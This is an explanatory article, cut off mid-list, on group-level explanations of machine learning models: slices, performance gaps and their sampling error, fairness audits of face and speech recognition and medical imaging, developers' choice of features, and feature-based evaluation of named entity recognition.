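# Explaining neural network behaviour by groups of examples and human-named features

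## What a group-level explanation is

A group-level explanation describes, in terms a person can understand, how a machine learning model behaves on a set of examples that have something in common, such as "It misses stop signs in snow." Most of these models are neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network's answers mostly match the correct ones. No one writes the resulting rules or can simply read them from the values, so developers tend to know how often a network is right on average, but much less about the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

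*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places explanations of a network on a scale from those that cover one output to those that cover the whole model, with explanations of a group in between. The paper illustrates this with an invented model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the fraction of the patient's relatives who have it. Over all patients, age matters more. Among young patients with many affected relatives, both features affect the prediction. Among young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, only age does, and among older patients, neither does. *CohEx* thus explains a group by the features that matter there. Most research on groups has the simpler aim of finding those on which the model is wrong more often.

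### One output and one group

A deliberately bad image classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) shows the difference between explaining one output and explaining a group. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They explained single outputs with LIME, a method introduced in the same paper. LIME greys out patches of a picture in many random combinations, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum that reproduces the classifier's outputs on copies close to the original. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For a husky mislabelled as a wolf, those patches were the snow.

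Someone without technical training learns from this that the background counted in this one picture. They have to guess how often the same thing happens and whether it will happen with the next picture. Many participants in the experiment guessed well. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. But the participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations.

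The same classifier also has a group-level explanation. On 60 further pictures, it labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. A dog owner who doesn't know what a classifier is can use this explanation to predict its mistakes.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call a short statement of this kind, when shown to a system's users, a "behaviour description". One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. A user who reads this knows to check the spam folder for marketing emails but learns nothing about how the filter works. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish behaviour descriptions, which state what pattern a system's outputs follow, from methods such as LIME, which try to show why the system produced an output.

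### The terms

An *example* is one input and its correct answer, such as a photograph and the label "stop sign". A *slice* is a set of examples that share a stated or discovered property. A *human-named feature* is a property that people have defined in words, such as "taken at night" or "more than 50 words long".

Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. The *performance gap* of a slice is the accuracy on a comparison set minus the accuracy on the slice, so a positive gap means the model does worse on the slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used all pictures containing the same kind of object as the comparison set. They accepted the statement "the model underperforms on this group" only when the gap exceeded a threshold, set at 20 percentage points for their main results.

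*Coherence* is the degree to which the examples in a slice share one describable property. Johnson and colleagues showed people slices that an algorithm had assembled from a model's errors. For one slice, three people independently wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza; for another, the three descriptions all differed. A coherent slice can still suggest a false claim about the model. For example, an algorithm that looks for errors may return twenty snow photographs that the model got wrong and leave out two hundred that it got right. The slice is coherent, but "the model fails in snow" is false. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the number of pictures that fitted a person's description had no significant association with whether the description was correct.

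Two more terms come up in the automated search for slices. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an example, chosen so that similar examples lie close together. These numbers are often the values in the second-to-last layer of the network under study. *Clustering* is any procedure that groups examples by closeness, without needing names for the groups.

*Held-out data* are examples that the developer keeps apart from those used to train the model or find a pattern. A network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them can overstate how well it does on new ones. Similarly, somebody who notices snow in a batch of errors has to use fresh photographs, not the same batch, to test whether snow is a problem.

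### Four bases for grouping

Suppose a phone application sorts pictures of pets. Its developers could group the pictures in at least four ways.

They could look for outliers, pictures whose embeddings lie far from all the others. A hairless cat in a knitted jumper might be one. They could also rank pictures by a *difficulty score*, which measures how hard an example is for the model and is usually computed from the model's training or internal layers. A grey cat behind a grey curtain would probably rank high.

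They could also consult the *training record*, the history of the model's loss (a number that grows with the size of its error), confidence or correctness on one example during training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues reduce this history to two numbers, the model's average confidence in the labelled answer and how much that confidence varies between passes through the data. If a picture of a dog is mislabelled "cat", the model's confidence in "cat" might be low on every pass.

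Or the developers could start from a human-named feature and take all the pictures shot at night.

Only a human-named feature gives a group its name at once. With the other bases for grouping, somebody must still look through the pictures and describe them, and they may have little in common. The cat in the jumper and an upside-down parrot, for example, are both outliers. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, get part of the way to a name by using the training record. They assemble small sets of examples of a known kind, such as mislabelled or atypical ones, and match other examples to the set with the most similar history of loss. This gives a name to the kind of problem. A developer who learns that a picture is "mislabelled" knows what to do with it, but a user cannot learn from that name which pets the application confuses.

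*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reports of errors may come in scattered and that sorting them into groups with a shared meaning is laborious. It proposes having a person confirm, one example at a time, that an error belongs with the others. Human-named features require work at the start instead, because someone has to think of a feature such as "night" and then a person or another model has to tag every picture. Zhang (2025), in *GH-ESD*, calls this approach "tag-then-slice" and contrasts it with earlier methods that cluster embeddings. Tagged features are readable from the outset, but a search over tags can't find a property that nobody thought to tag.

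### A worked example with snow

The following numbers are illustrative. A classifier labels 1,000 held-out photographs of road signs and gets 900 right. Fifty of the photographs show snow.

| Photographs | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| No snow | 950 | 870 | 91.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The performance gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points against the whole set and 91.6 − 60 = 31.6 points against the rest. The figures differ because the whole set includes the snow photographs, which lower its average. In general, the gap against the whole equals the gap against the rest multiplied by the share of examples outside the slice, here 0.95. The two gaps are therefore close when the slice is small. If snow filled half the photographs, the gap against the whole would be only half the gap against the rest, so readers need to know the comparison set to interpret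 a reported gap.

Fifty photographs are also a small sample of all the snow photographs that the classifier might be given. The usual rough 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n examples is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.60 and n = 50, this gives 0.60 ± 0.136, or about 46% to 74%. The data still clearly support the claim that the classifier does worse in snow, since even 74% is far below 91.6%, but a behaviour description that gave the 60% without its interval would mislead readers about how precise it is. The same arithmetic puts the gap between accuracy in snow and accuracy on the whole set at roughly 17 to 43 points, so we cannot tell from these data whether the gap passes a 20-point threshold like the one that Johnson and colleagues used.

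Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many photographs, 200 instead of 50. Researchers often have fewer. Johnson and colleagues estimated accuracy from at most 40 matching pictures per description and kept descriptions with as few as 15. With 15 pictures, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

The formula depends on two assumptions that a reader cannot see in the result. The first is that the 50 photographs are a random sample of all snow photographs. If they all came from one street, the interval would apply only to that street. The second is that someone chose snow before looking at the errors. A person who tries hundreds of features and reports the worst will find some groups that look bad by chance alone.

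In real cases, even the basic counts may be missing. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, raised a group-level concern that Tesla's driver assistance system fails to detect when glare or airborne obscurants have degraded its cameras, or fails to warn the driver in time. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, but without a count of successes we can't calculate an accuracy or a performance gap. Nine may also be too few, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. The concern was still serious enough for a deeper investigation, and NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in a letter of July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

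### Where a model fails and why

"The classifier fails in snow" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that the classifier does worse on snow photographs than on others. Counting right and wrong answers settles this, within sampling error.

It can mean that snow distinguishes the failing group. Suppose that 30 of the 50 snow photographs were taken in full daylight and the classifier gets 28 of them right, but it gets only 2 of the 20 dusk photographs right. Accuracy in snow is still 60%, but the classifier does about as well in daylight snow as it does elsewhere, so "snow at dusk" describes its failures far better than "snow". Even for the husky classifier, the obvious name, "snow", is imperfect, because a light background at the bottom of a picture had the same effect.

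It can also mean that snow causes the errors. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical case in which a real gap between groups suggested the wrong cause. Earlier researchers had found that models reading chest X-rays performed differently on men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Anatomy was an obvious possible cause. Olesen and colleagues clustered the X-rays, compared the best and worst clusters for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and noticed that they differed in how many patients had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The model was evidently using the drain as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and drains were not equally common in men and women. In one dataset, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The difference in performance between the sexes was statistically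 significant with the natural mix of patients (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers equalised the share of drains among men and women in the test set (p > 0.1).

Finding no significant difference does not prove that the gap is zero, and Olesen and colleagues note that the clusters also differed in patients' other illnesses. Still, the result is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap. Tests that change only the suspected feature in an image can provide stronger evidence.

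The distinction matters most to whoever has to repair the model. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built datasets modelled on the X-ray case, with a misleading shortcut that held for 95% of the training examples in one group and 80% in the other. They then applied four standard repair methods, each of which needs to know which groups to protect, and varied the groups. Some choices of group made the model perform worse than it did with no repair. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to build the repair around those groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes a similar point about models whose performance drops after the data changes. The people whose inputs have changed may not be the people for whom the link between input and outcome has changed, and each group may need a different correction.

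A performance gap between groups sometimes has little to do with the model, because one group's cases may be harder. For example, no classifier can read a sign that is completely covered by snow. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows mathematically, for several ways in which groups can differ, that even the best possible prediction for each group does not guarantee equal performance across groups.

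In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat finding a coherent set of errors, or slice, and explaining its cause as separate challenges. They criticise methods that ask a separate language model to describe a finished slice, because that model has no access to how the network reached its answers. Its description may fit every picture in the slice but name something that played no part in the errors.

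## Audits of working systems with groups chosen in advance

The most direct way to find out how a model's behaviour differs between groups is to choose the groups first and then measure the model on each. Researchers usually call this an audit when the system is already in use. The auditor labels every test example with its groups, computes an error rate for each group and each intersection of groups, such as women with darker skin, and reports the differences along with their sampling error.

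### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face "male" or "female". They grouped the faces by gender and skin tone. They chose skin tone over race because skin tone can vary widely within a race and racial categories vary between countries. They also knew that default camera settings suit lighter skin.

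Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women to measure how well a system works on them. A US government set of 500 people, for example, had about 22. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers then grouped the six types as "lighter" or "darker".

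| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the faces. For Microsoft, this is 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0, or about 6.3%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for about 70% of the errors. A customer who saw only the overall rate could not have known this. Breaking the results down by gender alone or skin colour alone would also have understated the problem, since Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, both far below the 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

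Intersections contain fewer examples than the groups they come from, so their error rates are less precise. If two groups have error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ faces, a rough 95% interval for the difference is (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). The portraits showed about 271 darker-skinned women and 318 darker-skinned men. Microsoft's error rates for these two groups differed by 14.8 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 20 points.

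The gap could have come from the photographs, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and included people of both skin tones. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors, so photo quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, only about 27 of these portraits showed lighter-skinned women, and a program with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time. The check also does not prove that skin tone itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

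All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This contrast suggests publicity helped, but the companies knew which portraits their programs had failed on, so the programs may have improved less on other faces.

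### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed, with Black speakers in three places in the eastern United States and white speakers in two places in California. They took 2,141 short clips from each group of speakers, 19.8 hours in total, and matched them by length and the speaker's age and gender.

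They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. The rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers across the five systems. Every system had a large gap, including Microsoft's, which performed best (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers). The rate was highest for Black men, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women.

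Average error rates understate the practical difference. If a word error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

The reported standard errors, which estimate how much each average would vary from sample to sample, are very small (0.004 and 0.003). But the clips came from only 73 Black and 42 white speakers, and clips of the same person tend to resemble each other. If the calculation treated the clips as independent, these standard errors are too small. The gap between the averages is probably too large for this to change the conclusion, but the problem is common in audits that test the same people many times.

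The label "Black speakers" also only roughly described the group that the systems served badly. The median error rate for Black speakers was 0.20 in Rochester, New York, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento, but it was 0.38 in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. A linguist went through 150 clips and counted features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. These features were rarest in Rochester and most common in Princeville, and clips with more of them tended to have higher error rates.

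Koenecke and colleagues then looked for which part of the systems caused the gap. The systems could produce at least 98% of the words each group spoke, so vocabulary was not the problem. The researchers also compared recordings of 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. On these phrases, most of the systems still had error rates about twice as high for the Black speakers, which points to pronunciation and rhythm. Regional accents might account for some of the gap, because all the white speakers lived in California and none of the Black speakers did.

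Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, audited four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking for nurses, all four did significantly worse for Black patients. The differences were largest for emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

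### Chest drains

In the face and speech audits, researchers suspected that a system did worse on a particular group before they measured anything. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach with reading through a model's errors. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of case, and that a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing.

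In one audit, researchers first tried listing the kinds of case in advance. A model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of those a radiologist had labelled as subtle. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them.

For collapsed lungs, a radiologist looked at X-rays that a well-known type of model had got wrong and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed-lung case in the test set by whether it had a drain. The researchers scored the model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without.

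The overall score of 0.87 was misleading because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Those patients were already being treated, so a detector is of little use to them. It could help patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, but they have no drain, and the model performed much worse on such cases than the overall score suggests.

Olesen and colleagues later found signs of the same shortcut by clustering X-rays. The case encouraged other researchers, including Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Domino*, to automate the search for such groups.

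A large gap may also come from wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset's labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal, so the model had been trained on wrong labels. They also thought the gap mattered little to patients, because joint disease is rarely urgent or surprising.

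### Police face searches in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent audit covers the software that UK police use to search a national database of custody photographs for a suspect's face. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by gender and across three ethnic groups.

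When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so by this measure it was almost perfect for everyone. Police also search for people who are not in the database, and in those searches any match is false. The software can limit false matches by discarding candidates whose similarity score is below a threshold. The next table gives the share of searches for absent people that still produced a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

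| Group | Volunteers | False match rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| All | 401 | 2.7% | 0.5 |

The rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, but that figure is not accurate for either the women or the men alone. The difference between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Asian women and Asian men is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the software is worse for Asian men.

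The gaps also depend on the threshold. At 0.9 the software made no false matches, but it now missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 9% of the white and 2% of the Asian volunteers. A statement such as "the software is less accurate for Black women" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the kind of error and the threshold.

A false match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, and how often this happens to a group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, 9% of these false matches would be Black women, who made up about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men made up about 69% of the arrests but would be 29% of the false matches.

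The laboratory tested an older version of the software. The software's maker told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions had much less bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

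The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests of a system that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. The volunteers each walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. At a threshold that police have used, there were seven false alerts, involving three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable at this setting, but three people are too few to detect any but the most extreme difference. At a slightly lower threshold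 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences became significant. The rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white volunteers.

The laboratory's judgement is defensible because its watchlist of 180,000 faces was far longer than those the police use. With a list of 18,000, the laboratory expected about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by at the higher threshold, so even a real difference between groups would affect few people.

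In the same audit, test conditions contributed to the differences in recognition rates between ethnic groups. The system recognised 93% of watchlisted volunteers on its best day and 84% on its worst, and more Black volunteers attended on the best day.

Face recognition systems still performed unequally across demographic groups in 2026. In September, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that results still differed between groups in the US government's tests of software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. In November, UK police inspectors found that the algorithm for searching stored photographs was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did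 not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, a problem that measuring errors by group does not fix.

Medical systems also do worse on some groups. Konforti and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which skin-lesion classifiers consistently did worse on melanoma, a dangerous cancer that is rare in the standard test sets. They also cite an earlier study in which such classifiers did worse on darker skin.

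### How the results reach the public

When Buolamwini and Gebru ran their audit, none of the three companies reported results on existing gender classification tests in its documentation. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed that developers publish each model with a "model card", a short document that describes the model's purpose and performance, with separate results for relevant groups and their intersections. Companies that release large language models often publish longer documents called system cards. Neither format by itself requires developers to test any particular group.

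Even a regulator may not hear about a known gap. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias in the police software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this reporting a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and medicine. Once the rules for these systems apply, developers will have to record a system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, in a technical file for regulators. The instructions for organisations using the system must also cover performance for such groups, but only "when appropriate". The Act does not list the groups to test, so developers will often choose them.

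### Groups that nobody labelled

These audits can only find gaps between groups that somebody thought to label. For example, the police software audits had 24 volunteers in a "mixed and other" category and gave no separate error rate for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of groups is limited by its author's understanding, and that a new treatment can make the list out of date by changing what appears in the images.

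Medical researchers usually group cases using hospital records, by attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that aren't in clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the records available to developers.

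## How people choose the features for a task

Buolamwini and Gebru could measure errors by skin tone only because they already suspected that skin tone mattered. Developers likewise need an idea of which features might matter for each new system. In interviews, they say these ideas come from their own experience, customers' complaints and news stories, and that they find it hard to reuse what other teams have learned.

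### Interviews with developers

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then ran an anonymous survey with 267 respondents. The teams worked on products such as chatbots, translation and tutoring software. Most interviewees wanted help working out which groups of people to consider. One technical director said that "these cohorts should be defined based on the domain and problem". The director suggested that for essay-grading software, the relevant question might be whether the writer is a native speaker, not the writer's ethnicity or gender. In the survey, 62% of those asked said help identifying groups would be at least "very" useful.

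A team may know which group its system fails on and still struggle to fix the failure. Customers of one image captioning system complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but often misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer on the team said that nobody there knew what all these people looked like, so they could not simply add the missing photographs. Some teams tried to learn from colleagues who built similar products, but one interviewee said that even within the same area, each problem had nuances that made it hard to create a general test.

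Holstein and colleagues looked for some of their interviewees on teams whose products had received bad press, so these people may care more about fairness than most developers. The survey percentages may therefore not hold for the whole industry. But if motivated teams struggle to choose groups, lack of interest cannot be the only reason for the difficulty.

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied how teams choose which groups to test. They recruited 33 people from ten teams at three companies, and seven of the teams completed two 90-minute workshops in which they planned how to test their own product on different groups. Each team named far more groups of affected people than one test could cover, and its members rarely agreed on which should come first. They considered how badly an error would hurt someone, but also how easily they could get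 data or fix the problem, whether a failure might go viral, and which customers mattered most to the business. One participant mentioned British English as a case the team could fix quickly, although its speakers are unlikely to be the people such products serve worst.

A published list of tested groups can reflect convenience and commercial interest as well as where the developers expected errors. A group's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the system works well for it.

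One participant complained that there was "almost like an infinite list of factors" and wanted the company to supply a list. They admitted that company-wide guidance was difficult, because the right groups depend on the task and even on the layout of the product's interface. As a compromise, they suggested a common list that every team must consider and then adapt. Privacy rules also kept several teams from collecting demographic information, and some considered asking their own colleagues for it. A participant pointed out that this would only capture "people who type like us, talk like us".

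Most of these teams made language products. The two workshops were two to six weeks apart, and no team had discussed the questions in between. The study is therefore better evidence of how people choose groups when a researcher asks them to than of what they do unprompted.

More recent interviews suggest that the difficulty persists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams still need to agree with the people affected on what fairness means in each context and how to measure it.

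These three studies are about groups of people, but Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, studied how data scientists work out a model's behaviour more generally. They describe the process as "sensemaking", in which someone gradually builds a mental picture of the model. They designed a tool around this theory and asked 10 data scientists to think aloud while using it to pick an image captioning model. The participants discovered and checked a variety of behaviours, and the tool's steps matched the way they thought. This makes the theory plausible but does not show that it is better than another, because the study had only ten participants and the tool was built to fit the theory. If the theory is right, people find many useful features only after looking at a model's outputs, so no list written in advance would contain them all.

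### Features for finding names in text

Language researchers have written some of their features as formulas, so others can check how widely they apply. In named entity recognition, a well-studied task, a system finds the names in a text and labels each one as, for example, a person, place or organisation. *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition* (Fu, Liu and Neubig, 2020) defines eight attributes for this task and illustrates them with "New York" in the sentence "Life in New York is fun."

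Three of the attributes depend only on the sentence and its labels. *Entity length* is the number of words in the name, here 2. *Sentence length* is 7, counting the full stop. *Entity density* is the number of names divided by the sentence length, here 1/7. A fourth, the *density of unknown words*, is the share of words in the sentence that never appear in the training data.

The other four come from counts over the training data. Two measure how often the whole name, or a single word of it, appears there. The last two measure *label consistency*, which for a name is:

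label consistency = (times the name appears with this label) ÷ (times the name appears)

Suppose "New York" appears 50 times in the training data, 40 times as a place and 10 times as a sports team. If the correct label in a new sentence is "place", label consistency is 0.8. If the sentence is about the team, the correct label is "organisation" and label consistency is 0.2. A system that relies on what the name usually means will get this second case wrong.

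Fu and colleagues tested 12 systems on six datasets, including news, magazines and tweets. They sorted the names into bands by each attribute and calculated an F1 score for each band. F1 combines precision, the share of names reported by the system that are correct, with recall, the share of true names that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if F1 rises with every step up the bands and −1 if it falls with every step. For one of the best systems, the average correlation was 0.87 for the label consistency of names and −0.92 for entity length, so it did better on consistently labelled names and worse on long ones. For sentence length it was only −0.09. Label consistency and entity length mattered on all six datasets. This agreement is more convincing than any single result, because with four bands a perfect correlation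 of 1 would occur by chance one time in 24. The importance of sentence length and word frequency varied between datasets, even though the task was the same.

Fu and colleagues also used the analysis to improve one system. When a name has low label consistency, the name alone is a poor guide to its label, so they gave the system several consecutive sentences at a time instead of one. Its F1 on weblogs rose from 66.35 to 76.42. On all five datasets they examined, performance improved most for names with low label consistency, but it often did not improve for long names. The extra sentences did not help on tweets, probably because neighbouring tweets in the dataset were mostly unrelated.

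Other researchers have reused these attributes for the same task. *SpanNER* (2021) uses four of them (entity length, sentence length, label consistency and the density of unknown words) to compare systems that label text word by word with systems that label whole phrases. Almost all the word-by-word systems did better on long names with low label consistency. *Enhancing Label Consistency on Document-level Named Entity Recognition* (2022) uses a similar set but adds document length, because its systems read whole documents.

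### The same features in other tasks

When the task changes, much more of the set has to change. *ExplainaBoard* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to 12 language tasks in a public tool that breaks down a system's results by feature. Adding a task always starts with someone defining its features. The tool has nine each for named entity recognition and translation, seven for summarisation, and two for judging whether a text is positive or negative. For summaries, researchers have used features such as compression, which measures how much shorter the summary is than the original. Compression doesn't apply to a system that labels names, because such a system doesn't shorten the text.

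The next table takes the attributes for names and asks what each would mean in two other tasks.

| Feature | Finding names in text | Judging whether a review is positive | Recognising road signs in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words in the name | Words in the review | No equivalent; the sign's size in the picture is closest |
| Density of names | Names per word | Easy to count, but with no obvious link to errors | Signs per picture |
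| Unknown words | Share of words not in the training data | The same | No equivalent |
| Frequency | Times the name appears in the training data | Almost always zero, since few reviews repeat | Countable only for a type of sign, since photographs rarely repeat |
| Label consistency | Share of the name's appearances with this label | Undefined for most reviews | Close to 100% for every type of sign |

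Label consistency is one of the two most informative features for names but is useless for signs. It is informative only when the same item appears many times with different correct labels. The label for a sign is its type, so every stop sign should be labelled "stop sign", and anything less than full consistency would only indicate labelling mistakes.

Features chosen for one set of images are no easier to reuse on another. An X-ray doesn't show the skin types that Buolamwini and Gebru used to group faces, and the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for in X-rays of lungs are irrelevant to X-rays of hips. Image quality matters in all of these tasks, but what counts as poor quality differs. A photograph taken at night may be too dark to show a road sign, while the time of day makes no difference to an X-ray.

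Features that describe the form of an input, such as its length or sharpness, are the easiest to reuse on a new task in the same medium. Features that describe its subject usually have to be chosen again, though they are often more useful to a non-expert. A person can see that a sign has snow on it, but would need access to the training data to check how consistently a name is labelled.

### Having a language model apply a feature

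People who know which feature they want may still settle for one that a computer can easily calculate. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website where developers share evaluations of their models, and found 17 kinds of feature. The most common were the subject area of a text, which the datasets already recorded, and its length. Only one of the 17, the topic of a text, required machine learning, and it was among the least used.

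Researchers who write tests by hand often want features that are harder to calculate. Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of 41 tests in an earlier collection would be difficult to turn into a simple program. One of these tests checks whether an author's own opinion counts for more than the opinions of other people the author mentions. Simple keyword searches also miss many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. After reading nearly a third of those reviews, the researchers added words such as "walk" and "near", and the search found 65%.

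Their alternative, SemSlicer, has language models decide whether each text has the feature. It works in these steps:

1. A person writes the criterion, such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, either with a fixed template ("Is the text related to Muslim?") or with a language model.
2. A language model, a person or both can improve the wording.
3. SemSlicer picks eight varied texts from the dataset by clustering their embeddings and taking one from each cluster.
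4. A strong language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, answers the question for these eight. If too few have the feature, it can write extra examples.
5. A smaller and cheaper model receives the question with the answered examples and labels the whole dataset.

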